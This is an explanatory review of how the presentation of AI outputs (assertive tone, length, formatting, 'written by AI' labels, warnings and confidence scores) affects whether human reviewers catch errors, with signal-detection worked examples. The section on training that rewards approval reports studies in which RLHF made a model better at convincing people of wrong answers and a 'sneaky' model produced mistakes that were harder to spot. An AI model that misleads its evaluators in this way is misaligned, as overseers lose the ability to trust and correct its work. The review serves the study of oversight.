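# How the presentation of model outputs affects whether reviewers catch errors

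## What happens when a person checks a model's work

In human review of AI output, a person decides whether a model's output is right before anyone uses it. The output may be an answer, a diagnosis, a photo label or a code change. Doctors review drafted notes, programmers review drafted code, and annotators rate the answers that developers use to train the next model. If an annotator overlooks a mistake, training can reward the model for making it. Whether reviewers notice a mistake depends on their skill and on how subtle the mistake is. It also depends on presentation: the output's tone and layout, the confidence score beside it, its links, the marks on it, and how much effort it takes to reject. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, studied these questions long before language models existed.

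In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote emergency department discharge notes, which record a hospital visit, by editing drafts from a language model. One of the 50 drafts audited recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the passage, but the least experienced left it in. Nothing in such a sentence looks wrong, so a reader can only catch the error by comparing it with what happened to the patient.

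### Where a mistake gets past the reviewer

The sixth physician may never have looked at the passage. Few people read every line of a draft with equal care, and whatever stands out on the screen draws their attention away from the rest. In visual search experiments, a cue on the screen can make people stop searching early. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* connects this effect to radiology, where software marks possible lesions and readers can rely too heavily on the marks.

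In at least one study, physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements. Biro and colleagues planted both kinds of error in AI-drafted messages to patients, and the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of each, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). This goes against the expectation that omissions are harder to catch because the draft contains no wrong line to notice. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from spoken consultations, says omissions may be difficult to spot for this reason.

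A person can also look straight at a mistake without seeing it. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023), in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, give the example of a repeated word that a careful proofreader misses. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. About 83% of them failed to notice a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, that the experimenters had put into the last scan. People also overlook what is in front of them when they use electronic prescribing systems.

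The physician may also have read the line, found it slightly odd, and decided that it was probably fine. Finally, a reviewer may be fairly sure that something is wrong and still let it stand, because correcting it takes time or because they were already about to approve it. These failures call for different remedies. A coloured mark might help a reader who would have skipped the line, but it does little for one who noticed the error and signed anyway.

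### Automation bias and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine says, or fails to say, in place of one's own checking. The term comes from aviation research, as the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, and researchers later documented the same tendency among clinicians. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error the person follows wrong advice: the software suggests the wrong diagnosis and the doctor adopts it. In an omission error the person misses something because the machine did not flag it: the software leaves a tumour unmarked and the radiologist passes over it as well. (Confusingly, some writers on AI-drafted notes use the same two words for false statements in a draft and for gaps in it.)

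The review singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on commission errors. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

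The suggestions clearly influenced people, but how much harm they did is less clear from these numbers, because part of the gap comes from the help that good suggestions gave. Over-reliance, strictly, means doing worse than the unassisted baseline on items where the AI is wrong, so measuring it requires a condition in which reviewers judge the same items without the AI. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the AI on items where it is right. A reviewer who overrules every suggestion will never make a commission error but will get no benefit from the tool.

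In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found that some studies report automation bias and others find little or none, even where the systems gave people a similar role. They write that overloaded users either accept whatever the system recommends, to save themselves work, or stop using it. They could not say why a given user does one rather than the other.

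### What a display can change

The display of a model's output can affect what reviewers pay attention to, how much effort checking takes, and what they believe before they start reading. Marks and ordering mainly affect attention. The effort of checking is easier to overlook. Confirming a claim may take one click or an afternoon, and people who use a model to save time have a reason not to spend that time checking.

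Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% reported checking at least sometimes and 13% always. A quarter compared the output with other sources, often through a search engine. Among those who did not check, some used the tools only for trivial things, and some trusted the model because they thought it drew on the whole internet. Others did not want the extra effort, including one who wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." The 75% is probably too high, because it is self-reported and checking reflects well on the person who reports it.

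Another answer matters more for subtle errors. Eleven percent said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. This saves effort, but Kelley and colleagues point out that if an output's only errors are hard to spot, nothing prompts a check.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a reviewer of AI drafts based on companies' financial statements. The experimenters had planted a defect in some of the drafts, and the model could look up the original statement one line at a time. It caught none of the defective drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. The single lookup landed on the defective line about twice as often as a random choice would have, so reading the draft helped the model choose where to look, even though reading alone caught no defects. The result is not direct evidence about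 people, but a person who has only the draft faces the same difficulty, and a display that puts the original line beside the claim makes each lookup nearly effortless.

Reviewers come to an output with a belief about how good the model is, and this affects how they check it. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram experiment raised reviewers' trust in the model. A label, a confidence score or a few months of good drafts can do the same. Warnings are meant to lower that trust. Respondents to the survey by Kelley and colleagues liked reminders to verify results but had little patience with general statements that AI makes mistakes, which most of them already knew. These preferences don't establish which warnings help people catch errors.

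### Sensitivity and threshold

Testing whether a display helps reviewers requires both the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs they flag, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs they flag. A higher catch rate alone does not show that the display helps, because a reviewer who flags everything catches every error. Signal detection theory gives a way to combine the two rates.

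The theory supposes that each output arouses some amount of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more on average than right ones, but both vary, so that plotting them gives two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds a certain level. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, and it measures how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones. The threshold, written c, is how much suspicion the reviewer needs before flagging. With H for the catch rate (the "hit rate") and F for the false-alarm rate:

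d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve's horizontal axis with a share p of the curve's area to its left, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. A d′ of zero means the reviewer flags right and wrong outputs equally often. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag outputs.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's score and reasoning for each quality, rated their agreement with it from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original, and had told the experts only that the assistant could be wrong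 and that they should verify its work. After screening, 26 planted errors remained, and the researchers compared them with 80 unaltered scores within one point of the reference answer.

If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the correct scores. The corresponding z-values are about −0.15 and −1.28, which give a d′ of 1.13 and a c of about 0.72. The experts therefore had a moderate ability to tell bad scores from good ones and tended to accept scores. They caught 29% of the scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Dong and colleagues also computed the chance that a planted error draws lower agreement than a correct score, which needs no cut-off, and got 0.77. A d′ of 1.13 implies 0.79, so the simple model fits well enough, although it pools twelve people who will not all have had the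 same threshold.

A reviewer with these rates who checks 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, catches 22 errors, misses 28, and flags 95 good outputs. A new display, such as a red warning banner, might make the reviewer flag more readily and raise the false alarm rate to 20%. If d′ stays the same, z(H) = 1.13 − 0.84 = 0.29, which is a catch rate of about 61%. The table adds a more trusting reviewer for comparison. Sensitivity (d′) is 1.13 in every row.

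| Threshold (c) | False-alarm rate | Catch rate | Errors caught, of 50 | Good outputs flagged, of 950 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 4% | 27% | 13 | 38 | 26% |
| 0.72 | 10% | 44% | 22 | 95 | 19% |
| 0.28 | 20% | 61% | 31 | 190 | 14% |

The banner raises the catch rate by 17 points, but the reviewer is no better at telling errors from correct outputs. The reviewer flags more outputs, which catches nine more errors but raises 95 more false alarms. Anyone who measures only the catch rate will mistake this for better judgment. The extra false alarms may be worth it when a missed error could kill a patient, but not when it would only waste a minute.

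*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested an AI judge on clinical texts that physicians had labelled. Adding an instruction that a text should also be complete raised the share of faulty texts the judge flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 52.8% to 72.9%. At the same false-alarm rate of 10%, the judge caught the same share of errors with either version of the instructions.

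The EduPanel experiment also distinguishes noticing an error from acting on it. The experts agreed much less with planted errors than with correct scores, but they revised their own scores at similar rates, in 21% of cases with planted errors and 17% with correct scores. Often they recognised that the AI was wrong and left their own score unchanged. This was usually the right response, because they had scored the videos before seeing the AI's opinion and could reject a bad score by keeping their own. In much review work, however, the model's draft goes out unless somebody changes it, so a reviewer who recognises an error and does nothing lets it through.

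### Why reviewers miss rare errors more often

The experts in EduPanel saw errors often because the researchers had altered 34 of the 120 scores. A reviewer of a good model may find an error in only one of every hundred outputs, and the rarity of errors by itself makes people more likely to miss them.

In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search displays somewhat like airport X-rays. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found much the same pattern when people looked for a tool among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and fruit. They missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 19% when one in ten did, and 31% when one in fifty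 did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, so training does not protect against it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

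*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers required much more evidence before reporting one, an average shift of 1.80 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which suggests that selective publication may have inflated the average, but the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt.

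There is a logic to it. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, the threshold that keeps total costs lowest, under the same bell-curve assumptions, is

c = ln[((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

With d′ at 1.13 and 5% of outputs wrong, the experts' threshold of 0.72 would be best for a reviewer who considers a missed error about eight and a half times as bad as a false alarm. If the model improves until only 1% of its outputs are wrong, and the reviewer still weighs misses and false alarms the same way, the best threshold rises to about 2.2 and the catch rate drops to about 5%. By this calculation, a reviewer who is this poor at telling good outputs from bad does best to approve nearly everything. Catching a larger share of the errors would require raising d′ or persuading the reviewer that misses are worse. The estimate of 22 catches in the example above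 is therefore optimistic, because it takes the catch rate from an experiment with many errors and applies it to work that has few.

Feedback makes the shift larger. Searchers who were told after every trial whether they had been right became more reluctant to report a target than those who got no feedback, presumably because being told they were right to report nothing kept confirming that targets were rare. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and start counting more items as members of the rare category. Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect for workplaces where people seldom find out whether they were right. Reviewers of model output often get little feedback too, although they might also learn that errors are rare from a published accuracy figure.

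Rarity also affects how long people look. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that rarity shifts a second threshold, the point at which a searcher gives up and answers that nothing is there. Fleck and Mitroff attributed many of the misses to hasty key presses. They let half of their 20 participants press a key to reverse the previous answer. For targets that appeared in one of every fifty searches, this group's miss rate was 27% before corrections and 10% after, so people had often noticed the target just after answering. With ten people in the group, the experiment was too small to show that rarity had stopped mattering altogether, and its trials took under three seconds each. Hasty key presses probably explain less about a physician who spends several minutes on a note than about an annotator who approves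 a label every few seconds. For slower work, mind wandering is a likelier cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to it, based on 60 people who searched for targets present 10% or 50% of the time.

The low-prevalence effect has proved hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of trials with many targets and with feedback raised the catch rate. The bursts also raised false alarms. The improved catch rate is part of the case for planting errors among real outputs.

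All of these experiments used pictures. The closest test on AI drafts is again the one with an AI reviewer, *Counting the Bandages*, in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 looked up more lines when the experimenters told it, truthfully, that errors were more common. It is still an extrapolation to say that people who read text for a living respond in the same way, but it fits what some respondents told Kelley and colleagues in their survey. They had checked the output carefully at first, found it reliable, and over time felt less need to check.

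## Tone, length, layout and the label "written by AI"

Reviewers who have stopped checking every claim decide which outputs to accept by what they can see at a glance, such as how sure the text sounds, how long and tidy it is, and whether a person or a machine wrote it. People usually write with more confidence and detail about subjects they know, so these are fair clues when the writer is human. They are poor clues to a language model's accuracy because its invented answers can be as fluent and confident as its correct ones, as Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin point out in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026).

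### Assertive wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early experiment on how much these clues influence annotators, using models that are now long out of date. One group of crowdworkers gave 900 short texts, most of them written by language models, an overall score from 1 to 5. A second group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less.

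Annotators can recognise a refusal just by reading the text, but to find a factual error they have to look something up. The instructions told the second group to use Wikipedia or Google. Judging by the pay, though, the typical annotator spent less than three minutes on a pair of texts and had to check each text for a long list of possible errors. Annotators' general impression of a text also affected the errors they marked. When the researchers included a text that answered a different prompt, annotators correctly called it irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in it, although it was no less accurate.

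In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the models' tone with a hidden instruction to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers then marked the errors. Because tone might change how many errors a model makes, the researchers also checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of texts in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

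| Tone of the text | Crowdworkers found an error in | Researchers found an error in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers were most suspicious of the cautious texts, which had the fewest errors. These texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Even if every mark the crowdworkers made was correct, they caught at most 9% of the faulty texts in the assertive version, 21% in the version with no instruction and 57% in the cautious version. These upper limits are rough because the researchers checked only 300 texts for factual errors, about 60 for each of five versions, so a few errors more or less would change the percentages noticeably.

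The experiment measured error detection, and annotators flagged errors less often when the text sounded more confident. They seem to have applied a higher threshold for flagging. They may also have become worse at telling right from wrong, but the published figures are group totals, so they do not show whether the crowdworkers and the researchers marked the same texts.

Complex language, another sign of expertise, did not have this effect. When the researchers asked for simple or complex language, the crowdworkers found factual errors about equally often in both. The effect of hedging phrases within an answer is a separate matter, closely tied to confidence scores.

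### Length and formatting

Annotators in the same study preferred longer texts, until the text became repetitive. In a 2025 paper, *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers with explanations of different lengths and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

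Layout affects preference in much the same way. A 2024 paper, *From Lists to Emojis*, found that human raters prefer answers with lists, bold text and links, and that models trained to predict human ratings also score these answers higher. Such results measure only preference. A list can make an answer easier to check by putting each claim on its own line, or it can merely make the answer look organised, and the preference score goes up in both cases.

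Programmers say that presentation matters to them too. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four security flaws in Java programs. Of the 93 people whose answers the researchers kept, 86% agreed that the readability of the fixes had influenced their choices, and 82% said the same of the comments in the code, but only 43% said so of the number of lines changed.

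Participants cited security most often as the reason for their choice, ahead of ease of understanding. A few said they were torn between the two, and those quoted in the paper chose the fix that seemed safer over the one that was easier to read. However, both fixes worked in every case, so the experiment could not show whether good comments make people more likely to accept a faulty fix.

### What happens when training rewards approval

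Developers use human ratings to train models, so models can learn whatever sways the raters. Hosking and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.68) between how assertive a text seemed and how highly people scored it. Llama 2, which its developer had trained on a large amount of human preference data, also sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. This finding comes from one model among five, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

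Wen and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2024, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training a model towards answers that people rate highly. The researchers had people judge a model's answers to questions about long passages of text and to programming problems, before and after RLHF. People had three to ten minutes for each answer, and the researchers compared their judgements with known correct answers. Training made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming problems.

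This result matters more for oversight than the preference studies do because the study measured whether people caught errors, and they caught fewer. Nobody had tried to make the model deceptive, but training can reward mistakes that raters overlook. Later reviewers may therefore face errors that have in effect been selected for being hard to see.

Developers could instead train models to produce work that is easy to check, a property that Kirchner and colleagues call legibility. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, also from 2024, they trained a model to solve school mathematics problems and a smaller model, the verifier, to judge whether its solutions were right. In helpful mode, the solver earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in "sneaky" mode for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The verifier learned from these attempts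 to fool it.

The benefit carried over to people. As training went on, people with little time became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky ones. The same procedure therefore produced one model whose work was easier to check and another whose mistakes were harder to spot, so the remedy depends on developers knowing which one they have. School mathematics also has definite answers to train against, and much of the work that people most need to review does not.

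### Telling reviewers that AI wrote it

Labelling an output as the work of AI made reviewers more deferential to it in one large experiment, but only when the output erred in one direction. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had. Half of the teachers saw an exercise that deserved 8, so the 5 was too harsh, and half saw one that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. Each teacher then graded the exercise, and the researchers measured how far that grade was from the correct one.

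When the grade was too harsh, the teachers ended up an average of 1.38 points from the correct grade if they thought it came from a colleague, and 1.58 points if they thought it came from AI. After adjusting for differences among the teachers, the estimated effect of the AI label was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the grade was too lenient, the averages were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for AI, a difference that chance could easily explain. The estimate for lenient grades is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. In a combined analysis, however, the label's effect did differ between harsh and lenient grades.

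The direction of the error mattered more than the label. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off. On average, the teachers undid about half of a harsh error and just over a third of a lenient one, regardless of who they thought had made it.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people take strictness in a machine as a sign of competence. The support for this is indirect, because the teachers rated the grader's ability only after they had chosen a grade, and the rating may be a justification for that choice rather than the reason for it. They also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases, though by less when the grade was harsh.

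Despite the paper's title, the teachers had little opportunity to miss the error. A list told them which of the five answers were right, and they only had to count, so the experiment measured their willingness to overrule a grade. No teacher saw a correct grade, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate or sensitivity. But since the evidence was in plain view, the likelier explanation is that teachers were more reluctant to overrule a strict machine.

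In the security experiment by Iannone and colleagues, participants were more likely to abandon their chosen fix when told that AI had written it. Language models had written both fixes, but after each choice the researchers told participants that a person had written one and a model the other, and let them choose again. Participants switched in 32 of 186 cases (17%) when told that a model had written their chosen fix, and in 12 of 186 (6%) when told that a person had. The 6% is a useful baseline, since some people will change their minds whenever they get a second look.

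The students accounted for nearly all of the difference. The professionals switched twice in 28 cases under either label, but 14 people are too few to establish that experience protects against the bias. In 73% of the written explanations for the second choice, participants did not mention who had written the fix, so most may have given the label little weight. Since every fix passed its tests and the researchers had confirmed that it worked, switching neither caught an error nor introduced one. The experiment therefore measured preference, and a preference for human work would help a reviewer only where that work was better.

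A label can also change how people read. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners while they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but comments attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage carried the label for only some reviewers.

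Reviewers looked longer at a passage when it carried the label. The extra time was negligible for short, simple code and reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a complex passage of 25 lines. Their eyes still jumped the same distance from one point to the next. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of close reading, so they conclude that the reviewers spent more time without being more thorough, although many reviewers said they had been more thorough.

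The extra time might still have helped. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which programmers who looked longer at faulty code found more of the faults. Their own files contained planted faults, but they did not score who found them, so the experiment gives neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the label itself. Fourteen reviewers said they used the prompt, and some switched between it and the code to check whether the code did what the prompt asked. They might have done the same with a human programmer's description of the task.

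Twelve of the 32 changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI to get the logic right focused on style and consistency, while those who did not trust it checked the logic. A label could therefore raise the catch rate for one kind of error and lower it for another, depending on what the reviewer believes about AI, and an average over all errors would hide this.

### Warning reviewers that AI makes mistakes

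A warning, unlike a label, tells reviewers why the source matters. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with a simulated medical task. Participants saw pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells and had to use the majority colour to decide whether a fictional disease was present. An AI recommendation appeared above each picture. It was right in 50 of 60 cases, and the 10 pictures it got wrong all had the same narrow majority, for example 60% dark cells.

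This design allows a fuller analysis than the label studies because it recorded what people did both when the AI was wrong and when it was right. The fairest comparison for the pictures the AI got wrong is with their mirror images, such as pictures with 60% light cells, where the majority was equally narrow but the AI was right. The first experiment tested two ways of stating the AI's accuracy, and the others tested a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The third also included a group that worked without the AI. The table gives the share of pictures that people classified wrongly, averaged across two versions of the task for the second experiment.

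| Experiment | What participants were told | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on mirror-image pictures, where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 5% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | No warning | 30% | 6% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 6% |
| 3 (243 people) | No warning | 35% | 3% |
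| 3 | General warning | 32% | 5% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI | 4% | 13% |

In the second experiment, the warning nearly halved the errors people made by following bad advice, without making them reject good advice more often. If we count rejecting the AI's recommendation as a flag, the catch rate rose from about 70% to 83% while the false-alarm rate stayed at 6%. By the usual formulas, d′ rose from about 2.1 to 2.5 and c fell from about 0.5 to 0.3, which means the warned group was both more willing to overrule the AI and better at choosing when to do so.

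The likely reason is that the task was easy. Anyone who looked at the picture could usually see the answer, so a warning that made people look for themselves instead of copying the recommendation would improve their judgement as well as make them more willing to disagree. If the output were a legal argument or a long proof, the same warning might only make reviewers more suspicious, because a second look is much less likely to show whether the output is correct.

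The third experiment repeated the test and did not find the benefit. Warned and unwarned people made errors at nearly the same rate while the AI was on, and by the same calculation the warning did not raise d′. Comparison with the group without the AI shows over-reliance in the strict sense. When the AI gave bad advice, people got about a third of the pictures wrong, compared with 4% for people who judged the same pictures without it. Good advice cut errors on the mirror-image pictures from 13% to 5% or less.

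In the first experiment, the difference between people who heard "20% wrong" and people who heard the equivalent "80% correct" was not statistically significant, although the experiment's wording suggests that "20% wrong" protects people better. The reliable difference was between people who heard "20% wrong" and people who heard nothing. It appeared only in the second half of the assisted pictures, as the uninformed group followed the AI more and more.

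Reviewers can know that an AI is sometimes wrong without knowing which of its recommendations to doubt. People in these experiments followed the AI even though they generally knew it made errors. In the first experiment, the people who heard nothing about its accuracy put its error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either other group's estimate, but they followed its bad advice most often. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who had used the AI said they had noticed it making mistakes.

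After the first 60 pictures, Vicente and Matute switched the AI off and had everyone continue alone. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning still misclassified 24% of the pictures on which it used to be wrong, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never used it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning kept people from adopting the AI's errors, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, which weakens the evidence that the warning helped.

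In the review by Blanchard and colleagues, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed results of the measures that organisations could easily adopt. Medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice just as readily as students who did not. In another study, warnings made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the false statements it produced.

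Blanchard and colleagues found it more promising to describe where a given system tends to fail, which helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. Megalokonomou draws a similar lesson from the grading experiment, telling Monash Business School that "it's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong." In Vicente and Matute's task, a specific warning would have been to look twice at pictures with a narrow majority of dark cells. To write such a warning, someone must first find the pattern in the errors.

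## Confidence scores and expressions of doubt

A confidence score, unlike a warning, gives the estimated chance that a particular output is correct, such as 92%, so reviewers can spend their time on the outputs with low scores. Whether they catch more errors depends on how well the scores separate correct outputs from incorrect ones, and on how reviewers treat incorrect outputs with high scores.

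### Where the number comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each possible next token. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky turned these probabilities into scores for fact-checking. They gave GPT-4o a statement, asked whether it was true or false, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. If "true" has a probability of 0.72 and "false" 0.24, the raw score for "true" is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.24), or 75%. This works well for one-word answers. In a long answer, token probabilities also reflect how predictable the wording is, so a correct claim in unusual words can get a low score.

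Another way to get a confidence score is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and count how often the answers agree. If 17 of 20 answers match, the score is 85%. The repeated runs cost money, and a model that has learned a falsehood may give the same wrong answer all 20 times.

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for a percentage. This works even when token probabilities are hard to obtain, but the replies tend to be round numbers. For GPT-4o, they were also less informative than token probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues classified statements as true or false according to which answer the score favoured. They classified 73.3% correctly using token probabilities and 67.5% using stated percentages, hardly better than the 66% they would have got by calling every statement true. With web search, the much newer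 GPT-5.6 Sol reached 86.4% using stated percentages, though there was no token-based score for comparison.

### Calibration and the errors it leaves

A score is calibrated if it matches actual accuracy, so that 80% of the answers marked 80% are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) describe in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

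ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

N is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, accₘ is the share of answers in that bin that are right, and confₘ is the average score of all answers in the bin. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers.

| Score | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points | 60 |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points | 90 |
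| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 10 points | 50 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 10, or 7 percentage points. The model is overconfident in every bin. A developer could reduce the ECE to zero by relabelling the scores as 90%, 70% and 50%, but the same 200 answers would be wrong, and 60 of them would still have the highest score. Marking all 1,000 answers 80%, the model's overall accuracy, would also make the scores perfectly calibrated, but reviewers couldn't use them to decide which answers to check.

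When a model improves, a larger share of its errors can occur in outputs with the highest confidence scores. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model produces 10,000 outputs, 9,000 with a confidence score of 99% and 1,000 with a score of 90%. The first group contains 90 errors and the second 100, so a reviewer who skips every output scored 99% misses nearly half of the errors.

The formula for the best threshold shows how such a score can help a reviewer. The table below uses the reviewer from the earlier examples, who has a d′ of 1.13 and considers a missed error 8.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Without scores, the reviewer knows only that 1.9% of all outputs are wrong.

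| Display | Errors caught among outputs marked 99% (of 90) | Errors caught among outputs marked 90% (of 100) | Good outputs flagged (of 9,810) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 14 | 15 | 151 |
| Score shown | 5 | 70 | 270 |

With the score, the reviewer catches 75 errors instead of 29, which is the main argument for showing it. But the reviewer catches fewer of the errors marked 99%, because a high score is a good reason to require more evidence before flagging an output. This happens even though the reviewer uses the score perfectly and reads every output as carefully as before.

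Real reviewers may not notice whether a score is calibrated. Nizri and colleagues tested this with 150 people who decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity based on a rain forecast, and 175 who decided whether to approve loans. For the rain forecasts, calibration cut the expected calibration error from about 9 points to less than 1. Calibration did not change how much people trusted the model or how closely their decisions followed its predictions in either experiment, although only 30 to 35 people saw each version of the scores.

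One explanation comes from prospect theory, which holds that people weighing risks treat high probabilities as lower than they are. With the settings Nizri and colleagues used, a stated 90% has the effect of about 79%. When the researchers exaggerated the calibrated scores to compensate, people's decisions followed the predictions more closely. This may not help reviewers catch errors, because the exaggerated scores are no longer calibrated and people also follow the predictions when they are wrong.

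### Learning what a score means

People can learn to correct for a misleading score if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people one-second animations of coloured dots, each followed by an AI's answer about which colour had more dots and a confidence score. Participants judged whether the AI was right and were immediately told whether it was. The colours always had equal numbers of dots, so only the score could help participants judge the answer. The AI was right half the time. Each participant completed 50 trials with one of four kinds of score.

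| Kind of score | How it related to accuracy | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Mostly right above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Mostly right only above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Mostly right above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Mostly right below 50% | 42% | 69% |

With the standard score, the catch rate rose from 52% to 82% while the false-alarm rate fell from 28% to 10%. d′ rose from about 0.6 to 2.2 and the threshold was almost unchanged, so participants got better at spotting errors without becoming more inclined to flag outputs. With the overconfident score, participants caught only 38% of the errors at first, but 81% by the end.

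Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that works in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. The model assumes that

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(s / (1 − s))

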